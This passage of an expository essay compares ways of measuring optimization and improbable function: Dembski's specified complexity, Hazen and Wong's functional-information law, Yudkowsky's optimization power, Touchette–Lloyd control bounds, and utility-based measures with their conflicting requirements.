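Some opponents of evolution have used improbabilities of this size to argue that living things must have had a designer. The best-known version is William Dembski's argument from "specified complexity", a phrase the chemist Leslie Orgel coined in 1973 to describe what distinguishes organisms from crystals and random mixtures. Dembski calls a pattern specified if it has a short description, and complex if chance would rarely produce it. A sentence of random letters is complex but not specified, while a Shakespeare sonnet is both. Dembski claimed that unguided processes can't produce patterns with both properties.

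At first Dembski set the threshold at a probability of one in 10¹⁵⁰, which is 498 bits. Twelve of the 35 protein families score higher than that. A later version of the test calculates

−log₂ [10¹²⁰ × φ(T) × P(T)]

and infers design if the result is above 1. P(T) is the probability of pattern T by chance, φ(T) is the number of patterns that are at least as simple to describe, and 10¹²⁰ is meant as a limit on how many opportunities the universe has ever had. For the flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria swim with, Dembski took φ(T) to be at most 10²⁰. Design would then follow if P(T) were below about one in 10¹⁴⁰.

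The extra factors are a sensible precaution, because an unlikely pattern is less impressive if there were many chances to produce it and many other patterns would have looked just as striking. But Dembski's calculation of P(T) for the flagellum assumes that its parts came together entirely at random, which biologists don't propose. A tiny P(T) counts against that hypothesis, but it doesn't measure the probability of the same result under mutation and selection, which can be enormously larger.

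Only one string of 100 binary digits is all 1s, so it has 100 bits of functional information against a uniform baseline, whichever method finds it. Blind guessing would take about 10³⁰ attempts. A search that starts from a string that is half 1s, flips one random digit at a time, and keeps a flip only if it adds a 1 would take about 450 flips on average.

Selection isn't guaranteed to do so well, because it needs a route on which enough of the intermediate steps work. Dembski relied here on the biochemist Michael Behe's claim that structures such as the flagellum are "irreducibly complex" and so couldn't have evolved gradually. Critics dispute that claim on biological grounds, but if it were true, it would be enough for Dembski's argument without the calculation of bits.

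Dembski also proposed a "law of conservation of information", according to which natural causes can pass on this kind of information but never create it. Erik Tellgren examined the mathematics in 2002 and found the law unsubstantiated. The forum discussion gives a counterexample for functional information. If a population contains two versions of a gene and carriers of the one that works better leave more offspring, selection makes that version more common, and the population's average functional information rises.

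Durston and colleagues describe their totals as measuring how hard it is to find a working sequence. That description invites a similar misreading, because it holds only for blind sampling.

### A proposed law of increasing functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose a law of nature that the functional information of a system will increase if many different configurations of it undergo selection for one or more functions. Two of them, Robert Hazen and Michael Wong, expanded the idea in a popular book, *Time's Second Arrow* (2026). They present the growth of functional information as a second arrow of time, consistent with the first, which is the growth of total disorder under the second law of thermodynamics.

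In the GBH interview *A Missing Law of Nature with Bob Hazen and Mike Wong*, Wong calls it a "bounded law" that applies only when a system has many interacting components, something keeps rearranging them, and there is selection for function. Function has a very broad meaning in the 2023 paper. For a mineral, it can simply mean lasting a long time without breaking down. On this view, minerals have evolved from about 20 kinds, which formed around aging stars, to more than 5,900 on Earth today. Stars evolve too, since they turn hydrogen and helium into the rest of the chemical elements.

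Wong and colleagues calculate no values for any of these systems. They concede that functional information analysis is "not currently feasible for most complex evolving systems", because there are too many configurations. Even after finding a configuration that works, researchers generally can't tell whether others would work as well or better.

Their most specific prediction is that acetylene on the surface of Titan, Saturn's largest moon, might form graphene, a sheet of carbon that holds hydrogen well. The stored hydrogen could help replenish the methane in Titan's atmosphere, which the chain of reactions depends on. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for graphene there. Finding it would fit the proposal, but graphene might also form through ordinary chemistry, with no selection for storing hydrogen. It would be hard to show that functional information had increased without values for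 it at two different times.

Carnegie Science, where Hazen and Wong work, acknowledges that some biologists object to the idea that minerals can evolve, because they consider evolution unique to living things. Wong and colleagues reply that Darwinian selection is one case of a wider process in which some configurations outlast others. Their reply shows that "evolution" can be defined this broadly, but measurements are needed to determine whether stars, minerals and organisms obey a common law.

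Another worry is that function depends on what the observer cares about. They answer that the number is objective once someone has stated the function and the environment. That is true of every measure of this kind, but it leaves open who chooses the function. Survival and reproduction are obvious candidates for organisms. The choice is much freer for a mineral or an atmosphere, and a researcher who picks the function after seeing what happened can nearly always find one that increased.

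Parasites and fast-growing microbes often lose genes and abilities, which is harder to reconcile with the law of increasing functional information. Wong and colleagues accept that functions no longer under selection may decline, but argue that a smaller genome can still mean more functional information for whatever function selection favors. This argument makes the law consistent with gene loss, but also harder to refute.

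The law is also partly true by definition. For a fixed set of configurations and a fixed function, functional information can never fall as the degree of function rises. Whether selection keeps raising the degree of function still has to be tested. In 2000, Adami, Ofria and Collier argued for a narrower version, in which the information can't decrease if the environment and sequence length stay fixed and the population is large, asexual and at equilibrium. Those conditions are strict, but they specify when the claim should hold and when it might fail.

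According to Wong and colleagues, functional information can increase when the function improves or when the number of possible configurations grows. The Avida counts show that having more configurations doesn't always increase it. Lengthening the programs from eight instructions to 30 multiplies the number of possible programs by about 10³¹, yet the functional information of self-copying falls from 27.8 bits to 23.2. Adding configurations raises functional information only if the new ones succeed less often than the old ones.

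The paper also states that the measure applies equally to "symbolic systems", including languages, scientific knowledge and computer code, because these too have many components, vast numbers of possible arrangements, and selection for the useful ones. For code, the claim is sound in principle. Researchers obtained an exact value for the eight-instruction replicators because the programs were short enough to list them all and a computer could check automatically whether each one copied itself. Most software is far too long for every possible program of its length to be listed, and much of it has no automatic test of how well it does its job.

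## Yudkowsky's optimization power compared with functional information

Yudkowsky arrived at nearly the same measure by thinking about minds rather than molecules. When a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city, the visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that the car will reach the airport. Someone who knows what a capable agent wants can often predict the result without being able to predict the steps. Yudkowsky wanted to quantify how strongly an agent steers events toward such a result.

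Suppose the drive passes ten intersections with three ways to go at each, which makes 59,049 routes. If nine of these, including the friend's, are at least as quick as the friend's, random turns would do as well about once in 6,561 drives. By the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, the friend's optimization power is then 12.7 bits. If the visitor assumes nobody was steering, such a quick arrival should also surprise them by 12.7 bits.

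### The same formula

Optimization power is the general formula with outcomes ranked by the agent's preferences. If there are N equally likely outcomes and the agent likes M of them at least as much as the one achieved, optimization power is −log₂ (M / N). Functional information is −log₂ [M(E) / N], where M(E) is how many of a system's N possible configurations perform a task at least as well as level E. The two formulas are identical if the outcomes are the system's configurations, the agent prefers one configuration to another exactly when it performs the task better, and E is the level achieved.

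Biologists sometimes use unequal probabilities too, as Adami and LaBar did with the instruction frequencies of known replicators.

### Where the two measures come apart

The formulas agree, but people apply them to different things. Hazen and colleagues imagined sending messages to a fire department, and one of these, FIREONMAIN, has about 37 bits of functional information as a string of letters. Optimization power is calculated by ranking outcomes in the world, and the outcome here is that the fire engines came. If there was an even chance that a neighbor would have called them anyway, the sender scores 1 bit, as would a sender who got the same result by shouting from a window.

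Another difference is that optimization power ranks outcomes by the agent's preferences, whereas functional information uses a task chosen by an observer. Suppose the sender was an arsonist who meant to misdirect the fire engines but gave the correct street by mistake. The engines' arrival is the worst outcome by the arsonist's preferences, so its optimization power is 0 bits. The letters still have 37 bits of functional information, because they perform the observer's task regardless of what the sender wanted.

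The baselines also differ in how people can check them. Chemists who disagree about how many RNA molecules bind GTP can test more molecules. But if people disagree about whether the neighbor would have called, they disagree about something that didn't happen, and each can correctly calculate a different score from their own beliefs.

Yudkowsky does describe one use that comes close to the biologists' measure. Few people value a Toyota Corolla for its own sake, but one can rank possible machines by how useful they would be for transport. Very few arrangements of the same materials would be as useful as the car, so it counts as optimized and has high functional information for the task of transport.

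### Preferences chosen after the fact

Any result looks highly optimized to someone who picks the preferences after seeing it. Every sequence of 30 fair coin tosses has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so an agent who wanted exactly the sequence that came up would score 30 bits.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to ask whether assuming an agent shortens the description of what happened. If the tosses look random, stating the supposed preference means writing out all 30 of them, so the assumption doesn't shorten the description. If all 30 are heads, "it wants heads" is shorter than the full list. Even then the agent may be unnecessary, because "the coin always lands heads" is just as short. Assuming an agent is most useful when someone can predict the final outcome but not the steps, as with the drive to the airport.

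This rule is stricter than the one biologists usually apply when they choose a function. It resembles the factor in Dembski's formula that allows for other patterns with equally short descriptions. It also makes measurement harder. An analyst who doesn't know an agent's preferences must use some of the evidence to infer them, and can't count that evidence again when measuring the agent's power.

### Easy tasks with enormous scores

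The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the measure can give an easier task a higher score. His first example is to output 10 million binary digits with no two neighbors different. A few lines of code can do this, but only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. His second example is to output 10 million binary digits that form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. This is much harder, but far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits.

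Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because a person sees the general solution at once, without noticing the work of finding it. Someone who could only submit random strings and hear "right" or "wrong" would find it harder than the song. (The reply speaks of alternating digits, which would also leave two valid strings.)

The reply is correct about random strings, but it implies that the score doesn't measure difficulty for anyone who can write a program. A baseline that generates random computer programs and runs them comes closer to measuring this. If a program of 200 binary digits can print ten million 0s, random programs will print them at least once in every 2²⁰⁰ attempts on average, so the string scores at most 200 bits. A song would probably score more, since a program that composes one is likely to be longer.

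Even when tasks are comparable, two systems can get equal scores for solving problems of very different difficulty. A participant in *How to measure optimisation power*, an online discussion from 2012, compared subtraction with finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. An ordinary calculator can subtract, but computer scientists generally believe that no method solves every case of the logical problem quickly. If someone chose examples of each problem on which a random guess was equally likely to succeed, a calculator would get the same score as a machine that could solve some of the hardest problems in computing.

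Yudkowsky treats this as a confusion between optimization power and impressiveness. People judge how impressive a solution is against what they could have found without effort, so their baseline already includes human intelligence. A solution that is obvious to a person may be very improbable for a chimpanzee or a snail. He thinks this partly explains why critics in 2008 saw no progress in AI. They compared machines with ordinary people instead of with chance, and on many problems the machines' solutions were worse than the one any person would find obvious.

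Optimization power also differs from impressiveness in how it counts repeated successes. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had to find good moves anew in every game, so its bits of optimization add up across games. An observer impressed by Deep Blue credits its programmers once, for writing the program. Yudkowsky concludes that impressiveness is too complicated to be the basic measure, because it depends on how humans narrow a search.

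That seems a fair defense of the definition, but it limits the number's uses. Finding out whether an AI system can do things that people can't requires a human baseline, which bits relative to random noise don't provide.

### Removing the agent from the baseline

The two buttons described earlier, one for the best possible world and one for a taco, score so differently only if the baseline is a random draw from all possible worlds. If the baseline is a person who presses one of the two buttons at random, the best world has a probability of 1/2 and scores 1 bit, and the taco scores 0. The remaining bits come from the existence of such a button and would be credited to whoever built it, or to luck.

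This answer works only because the alternative to the agent's choice is obvious. In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, uses the drive to the airport to show why the alternative is often unclear. The visitor knows the friend is competent, so if the visitor imagines many possible drives using everything they believe, the turns vary but the car nearly always arrives on time. A quick arrival therefore scores close to 0 bits. To get a useful baseline, the visitor must forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport but remember the streets, the traffic and the car.

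Demski doubts that there is a general method for comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent, and suspects that any such method would first have to detect agents in order to remove them. If so, the measure can check how strong an already identified agent is, but it can't find agents. A reader replied that people often make such comparisons, for example by imagining how a typical person would have handled a friend's situation. Demski agreed but remained skeptical that anyone could formalize this step mathematically without already having a way to detect agents.

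A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* worried instead that the better someone understands an agent, the less its success surprises them. A programmer who knows exactly where a search will end might then have to conclude that it isn't optimizing at all.

This misreads the measure, because the surprise is always conditional on there being no optimizer. One reply gave the example of a room-tidying robot. If the room had a 1/2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits, however well the owner understands the robot. The score rises if the owner becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy without it. The reply also suggested replacing beliefs with a controlled experiment that sets up the same messy room twice, with the robot present only once.

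The experiment works for a room, but Demski's difficulty arises again when people react to the agent's absence. A company that switches off an AI system may hire programmers or buy a rival system, and it isn't clear which of these responses belong in the baseline.

### Trials, resources and intelligence

The formula also ignores how many attempts an agent makes and the resources they use. An early commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the score therefore depends more on the size of the problem than on the merit of the method. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic gave the example of exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. With enough time, it gets the highest possible score on any finite problem without any cleverness.

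Another participant replied that limits on time and memory already affect the outcome. If someone will smash a machine in a year, and it spends that year on an unfinished search, it achieves nothing and scores zero. The critic largely accepted this, but pointed out that the same search then gets different scores with ten minutes and with ten years. They resolved this by scoring a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, instead of an algorithm.

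That makes the score well defined, but it still doesn't distinguish good methods from those that simply make many attempts. One way to separate them is to give the baseline the same number of attempts. The best result of a million random attempts typically scores about 20 bits without this adjustment, as in the Avida samples. The search described earlier, which flips one digit at a time, reaches a string of 100 1s in about 450 flips. The probability of finding that string in 450 random guesses is about 450 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the result still scores 91 bits. Exhaustive search would score close to zero on the same basis.

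Yudkowsky chose a different correction in a follow-up essay, which *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarizes. He measures intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used, or by the amount of optimization that went into making the system. He calls intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "cross-domain" means that it works on many kinds of problem. A system that can optimize on only one kind therefore doesn't qualify, however many bits it achieves. Evolution produces organisms, which are extremely improbable arrangements of matter, but it is stupid compared with people by this standard because it needs so many generations to produce them.

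Each part of this definition resembles earlier definitions of intelligence. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, draws on a catalogue of 71 definitions of intelligence compiled by the AI researcher Shane Legg. Legg and Marcus Hutter emphasize achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and Ray Kurzweil emphasizes making the best use of limited resources. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum define intelligence as finding an adequate solution quickly in a seemingly immense search space, which comes closest to counting bits.

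However, dividing by the number of attempts makes a random search look less intelligent the longer it runs. A search of 1,000 attempts typically gains 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per attempt, while one of a million attempts gains 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per attempt, so the same method scores 500 times lower. Giving the baseline the same number of attempts avoids this problem, but it doesn't account for other resources such as money or equipment.

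### The fool with a bank password

Another objection to *Measuring Optimization Power* concerns money. Suppose a fool learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The fool can now bring about outcomes that Einstein can't, and so has more optimization power, though nobody would call the fool more intelligent. Dividing optimization power by resources corrects this only if the account's balance counts as a resource. If only time and effort count, the fool is still rated extremely intelligent, because typing a password takes little of either.

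The fool's advantage is a small piece of information. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) proves a limit on how much such information can help a controller remove entropy from a system. A controller is anything that acts on a system to change its state.

Removing entropy is related to optimization but isn't the same thing. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world survives. Forcing it to "survive" removes 1 bit of uncertainty about something that matters. The laws of physics require at least as much entropy to appear elsewhere, perhaps as waste heat that nobody cares about. A controller that always forced the switch to "destroy" would remove just as much uncertainty.

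In the simplest example, a system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can only leave it alone or flip it. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) added a version in which the controller's sensor sometimes makes mistakes.

| What the controller does | Bits observed | Final state | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
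| Always leaves the system alone | 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 bits |
| Always flips it | 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 bits |
| Looks, and flips it only if it is 1 | 1 | Always 0 | 1 bit |
| Does the same with a sensor that is wrong one time in ten | 0.53 | 0 nine times in ten | 0.53 bits |

A controller that can't see the state achieves nothing here. Otherwise, each bit observed removes one bit of entropy. The general theorem is

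ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

ΔH is the entropy of the system before the controller acts minus its entropy afterwards. ΔH_blind is the most entropy that any controller could remove without observing the system. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the starting state X and the controller's action C, the average reduction in uncertainty about X from knowing C.

The 2004 proof, which *Proof Explained* works through in detail, has four steps. H(X|C) is the entropy of the starting state X given the action C, and X′ is the final state.

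1. Sort all the cases by the action that the controller chose. Within each group it does the same thing every time, just as a blind controller would.
2. It therefore removes at most ΔH_blind within each group. Averaging over the groups gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind.
3. Not knowing which group a case belongs to can only add uncertainty on average, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
4. The entropy removed, H(X) − H(X′), is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_blind. The difference H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

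The blind term is necessary because in some environments a controller can remove entropy without observing the system. If the controller also had a button that set the system to 0 from either state, it could remove 1 bit of entropy by pressing the button without observing the state. A drop in entropy is therefore evidence of observation only if it exceeds what a blind controller could achieve.

This term is also easy to misunderstand because it covers every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. *Proof Explained* shows why with a guessing game. The system is a string of five binary digits, and the controller submits a guess. A correct guess changes the system to 00000, while a wrong one changes it to a random string other than 00000.

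Suppose two strings are equally likely at the start, which is 1 bit of entropy. A controller that sees the string always ends at 00000 and removes that bit. A blind controller can do no better than guess one of the two, which raises the entropy to about 3.5 bits, an increase of 2.5. If the theorem used that change for ΔH_blind, it would imply that 1 bit of observation can't stop the entropy from rising, which is false. But if the starting string is certain, a blind controller can submit it and finish with no entropy, so ΔH_blind is 0 and the theorem correctly allows the sighted controller to remove 1 bit.

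Researchers who study agents can use the theorem in reverse, to infer from a system's results that it must be observing its environment. This gives a minimum for how much the system observes, which is often well below the actual amount. In a milder game, where a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, a controller sees four of the five digits of a random string and reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. A blind controller can remove at most 1 bit in this game, so the theorem implies only that the controller observed at least 1.17 bits, when it actually observed 4. In the harsher game, the right starting distribution raises this minimum to the full 4 bits. Testing a system where mistakes do more damage can therefore reveal more about what it observes.

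The theorem also covers systems that become less predictable on their own. If every available action doubles the range of states the system might be in, a controller must observe at least 1 bit at each step just to stop the uncertainty from growing. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general cost functions, which can take account of which states are undesirable. (Measures of optimization that use utility functions have problems of their own.)

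### How much one observed bit can unlock

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, asked how many bits of optimization a single bit of observation can allow, and conjectured that the answer was at most one. Wentworth measured optimization by how reliably an agent can steer an outcome toward whichever goal it receives, expressed as how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome.

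The discussion that followed produced a counterexample much like the fool's bank account. Suppose an agent can write a million-bit message, but only if it also supplies a random 50-bit password. An agent that doesn't know the password has a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so on average it writes about a billionth of a bit. An agent that has observed the password can write all million bits, so 50 bits of observation have increased its optimization by about a million bits.

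This doesn't contradict the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. Imagine an account that holds a million unpredictable digits, which anyone with the password can overwrite. The theorem's starting distributions include one in which the password is already certain, and there a blind controller could use it to remove a million bits of entropy. ΔH_blind is therefore at least a million bits. Because this term already includes the password's leverage as part of the environment, the theorem places no tight limit on what the password can do.

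That also seems the best way to understand the fool. The account could already produce large effects, and the password determines who can use it. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a 2023 follow-up to Wentworth's question, accepts that there is no fixed limit on how much optimization one bit of observation can unlock, but stresses that the world must already be set up to allow it. Bank accounts, safes and nuclear launch codes are set up this way, but most of the world is not. If it were, anyone who came across the right few words could transform it.

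In the password example, learning one more digit doubles the chance of guessing the rest, and so doubles the average amount that gets through. Observing a bit can arguably rarely do much more than double the result, because an agent that can't observe an even-odds fact can guess it and be right half the time, so it should manage roughly half of what it could have done by looking. This can't be an exact rule, because observing one bit in the two-state system raises the result from 0 bits to 1. Nobody in the discussion proved a general limit.

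## Measures built on utility functions, and why their requirements conflict

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power requires only a ranking of outcomes. A ranking is enough to score a single result, but an agent acting under uncertainty has many possible results, so their scores have to be combined. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel average them, weighting each outcome's score in bits by its probability, but this average can rise when the results get worse.

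### Gaining bits while losing value

In a follow-up the same year, they gave a counterexample with three outcomes that are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. A utility function's numbers show how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, so 10, 16 and 18 would describe the same preferences. With either set, the middle outcome is worth exactly as much as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst.

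By the ranking alone, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits, the middle one 0.58 and the worst 0.

| Results | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| The middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| An even gamble on the best and the worst | 2 | 0.79 |
| The baseline, left alone | 2.33 | 0.72 |

The gamble scores the most bits even though it lowers expected utility below the baseline. Securing the middle outcome is an improvement, but it scores less than doing nothing.

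Alex Altair, who studies the theory of optimization, had described the underlying problem in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). Suppose an agent reaches an outcome that the baseline matches or beats one time in ten, which scores 3.3 bits. The score is the same whether the agent missed vastly better outcomes in the top tenth or avoided disasters in the other nine tenths.

### Attempts to count how much better

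Altair wanted a measure that is positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. Altair also thought that constant optimization power should produce exponential growth in expected utility, because successful optimizers can use their gains to get better at optimizing. The plain rate of change fails the growth condition. Dividing it by expected utility fixes this but gives the wrong sign when expected utility is negative, so Altair tentatively divided by the absolute value instead:

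optimization power = (rate of change of expected utility) / |expected utility|

The relative gain depends on where the utility scale has its zero. In the three-outcome example, securing the middle outcome raises expected utility from 2.33 to 3, a relative gain of 29%. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but reduces the gain to 5%. Altair suggested that there might be a natural zero, the point at which an optimizer has no resources left. That would make the formula well defined, but it adds an assumption that ordinary utility theory doesn't need. A commenter also doubted the growth condition, arguing that exponential growth should need increasing power and that constant power should give slower growth.

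MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to keep the form of Yudkowsky's measure. Instead of the share of baseline probability on outcomes at least as good as x, they used the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from those outcomes. They counted utility upward from the worst possible outcome, so that the choice of zero would make no difference:

bits = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_worst), over y at least as good as x / Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_worst), over all y ]

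If three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best scores 0.81 bits. The middle outcome scores 0, the same as the worst, although it is nearly as good as the best.

The scores also depend on outcomes that can't happen. Adding a fourth outcome with utility −1,000 and zero probability changes the middle score to 0.58 bits and the best to 1.58. Measured from −1,000, the original utilities become 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, which are so similar that weighting by them makes almost no difference. The scores return to those of the plain ranking, losing the correction that the utilities were supposed to provide. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that such an outcome can push the score arbitrarily low, but their formula doesn't produce that result. One reader proposed measuring utility from the status quo instead of the worst outcome. If that means the baseline's expected utility, the denominator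 is always zero.

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) takes a different approach, based on codes. An efficient code uses −log₂ q bits to describe a state of probability q, so more probable states get shorter descriptions. If a code is designed for a world that probably contains a house, a pile of lumber takes more bits to describe than a finished house. A builder who turns the lumber into a house therefore shortens the description of the world.

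Any utility function over a finite set of outcomes can supply such a code. One gives each outcome a target probability proportional to 2^u(x), which for utilities 0, 3 and 4 means 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64. The middle outcome then takes 1.64 bits to describe, and the even gamble takes 2.64 bits on average. The difference of 1 bit equals the difference in expected utility, and this holds in general:

average description length = constant − expected utility

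So maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing description length. Wentworth splits this length into the entropy of the results plus KL(results‖target), the KL divergence of the results from the target distribution. The essay writes the two distributions in the opposite order, as a reader pointed out. In the example, the KL divergence is 1.64 bits for both options, and the gamble's description is one bit longer because its result is uncertain.

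The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't give a unit for optimization. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 leaves the preferences unchanged and doubles the difference between the options to 2 bits. Wentworth acknowledges that multiplying the utilities by any positive number gives an equally valid target. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that these bits are just relabeled units of utility.

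Fixing the scale requires information beyond the agent's preferences. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines an agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to it. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that real systems only tend to choose better options, and that the strength of this tendency could set the unit. Another reader asked where that number would come from.

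### What six requirements leave

In their follow-up, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed what a good measure should do and then asked which formulas qualify. Let p be the baseline distribution, q the distribution of results, u the utility function and OP(p, q, u) the score. E_q[u] is the expected utility under q. They required that:

1. Small changes in p, q or u never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number doesn't change the score.
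3. Adding a constant to all the utilities doesn't change it either.
4. The score is zero when E_q[u] = E_p[u].
5. A distribution with higher expected utility always scores higher.
6. The score of a mixture is the average of the scores: OP(p, λq + (1−λ)r, u) = λ OP(p, q, u) + (1−λ) OP(p, r, u), for any distribution r and any λ from 0 to 1.

The averaging rule comes from the analogy with information theory, where entropy is the average information of individual outcomes. The measure was also meant to be "interesting and not weird", so it should reveal something that expected utility doesn't, and it shouldn't depend on outcomes that can't happen.

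Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over results, satisfies the averaging rule and doesn't depend on the unit or zero of utility, but it fails the other three requirements. The example above shows two of these failures, where the unchanged baseline scores 0.72 bits and the gamble outscores a distribution with higher expected utility. The score can also jump. If the middle utility rises from 3 to 3.999, the best outcome still scores 1.58 bits, but at exactly 4 the two outcomes tie and the score drops to 0.58.

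The six requirements together allow very little. By the averaging rule, the score of any distribution is the average of f(x), where f(x) is the score for reaching outcome x with certainty. So f works like a utility function, and it has to rank all gambles in the same order as u because higher expected utility must score higher. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility implies that two such functions can differ only in their zero and unit, so f(x) = a·u(x) + b for some positive a. The score must be zero when expected utility is unchanged, which determines b and leaves

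OP(p, q, u) = a (E_q[u] − E_p[u])

The remaining requirements restrict only a, the unit. It has to halve when someone doubles the utilities, and it can't jump.

In the three-outcome example, the middle outcome is worth exactly as much as a 3/4 chance of the best and a 1/4 chance of the worst, so any qualifying measure must give it the same score as that gamble. The baseline must also score zero. These two conditions put the scores of the worst, middle and best outcomes in the ratio −7 : 2 : 5, whatever formula the measure uses.

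A rescaled gain in expected utility can therefore meet all six requirements. The requirements conflict only with the further aim of finding a measure that reveals something new. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result "moderately strong evidence" against finding an interesting measure of this kind. The evidence is not conclusive because the scaling factor a might still depend on the baseline and the utilities in an informative way.

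Readers responding to Altair's essay and to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed using the standard deviation of utility under the baseline as the unit. Securing the middle outcome then gains 0.39 standard deviations, and taking the gamble loses 0.20. These figures don't change if someone rescales the utilities or adds an impossible disaster. Unlike expected utility alone, they can be used to judge whether a gain is large compared with the baseline's ordinary variation. This seems a useful measure, though it isn't in bits and is undefined if the baseline has no variation. The reader who proposed it in response to the later essay also suggested that, for strong optimizers, a scale on which the highest possible utility scores 1 might be better. On that scale the two options score 0.4 and −0.2.

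The result doesn't cover measures that give up one of the requirements, and some of the requirements are open to dispute. One reader objected that getting away with an armed robbery may take more optimization than getting a menial job, even if the job pays more. A measure of difficulty would therefore not have to rise with expected utility. The authors found this reasonable, but thought that one might want to credit only useful optimization.

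The requirements also cover only a single change from p to q. Shannon required that the information from independent events add up, and a similar rule for a series of optimization steps might lead to a better measure. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered this the most interesting direction for further work.

### The least change that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, suggested giving up the averaging rule. Garrabrant's measure starts from "disturbance", meaning how far the probabilities have moved from the baseline regardless of whether the change is good. The score is the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least as much expected utility:

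OP = minimum of KL(p‖r), over all distributions r with E_r[u] ≥ E_q[u]

Shifting the three probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 gives the same expected utility as a guaranteed middle outcome. The KL divergence for this shift is 0.14 bits, so securing the middle outcome scores 0.14 bits. Securing it actually changed the probabilities far more, because it eliminated the other two outcomes, but the extra change did not raise expected utility and so adds nothing to the score.

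The score is negative when expected utility falls. Its size is the smallest change to the results, measured by KL(q‖r), that would return expected utility to the baseline's level. The even gamble scores −0.02 bits.

This measure satisfies the other five requirements but breaks the averaging rule. If two outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, raising the chance of the better one to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and raising it to 70% scores 0.13. A 70% chance is an even mixture of the 90% chance and the baseline's 50%, so the averaging rule would give it 0.37 bits. Without that rule, the score of a distribution isn't the average of scores for single outcomes, so an analyst who has seen one result can't score the system from it without knowing how likely the other results were.

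### How functional information fits in

Functional information also turns out to be a smallest disturbance. Let A be the set of results at or above some threshold, and let p(A) be their total baseline probability. Let p_A be the baseline restricted to A, which is the distribution produced by running the baseline repeatedly and discarding every result below the threshold. Inside A, p(x) = p(A) × p_A(x). For any distribution q that stays entirely within A, it follows that

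KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)] = KL(q‖p_A) − log₂ p(A)

KL(q‖p_A) is never negative and is zero only when q equals p_A, so the smallest possible value of KL(q‖p) is −log₂ p(A). This is the general formula for optimization power. With a uniform baseline, p(A) is M(E)/N, and the formula gives functional information.

In the earlier example of eight equally likely outcomes, a system that produced the best two equally often had a KL divergence of 2 bits, the minimum for any system that always produces one of those two. A system that always produced the best outcome had a divergence of 3 bits. The extra bit comes from favoring one acceptable outcome over the other.

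Functional information has the same structure as Garrabrant's measure, except that it requires results guaranteed to meet a threshold instead of results that reach an average. It also uses the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(results‖baseline), while Garrabrant's measure of gains uses KL(baseline‖results), which is infinite for any guarantee that excludes an outcome the baseline allows.

The direction matters for systems that succeed only sometimes. If success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, the smallest changes that would match a given success rate are as follows.

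| Chance of success under the baseline | Chance with the system | KL(results‖baseline) | KL(baseline‖results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 50% | 4.0 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 50% | 9.0 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 1 in 1,024 | 99% | 9.8 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 99% | 19.7 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in 1,024 | 100% | 10 bits | Infinite |

Garrabrant's direction measures reliability and barely depends on how rare success was without the system. The direction that matches functional information depends on both, and its score never exceeds the score for certain success. It seems the better choice for measuring how improbable a system's results are. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note that other measures of disturbance would also work, so Garrabrant's idea doesn't depend on which direction is used.

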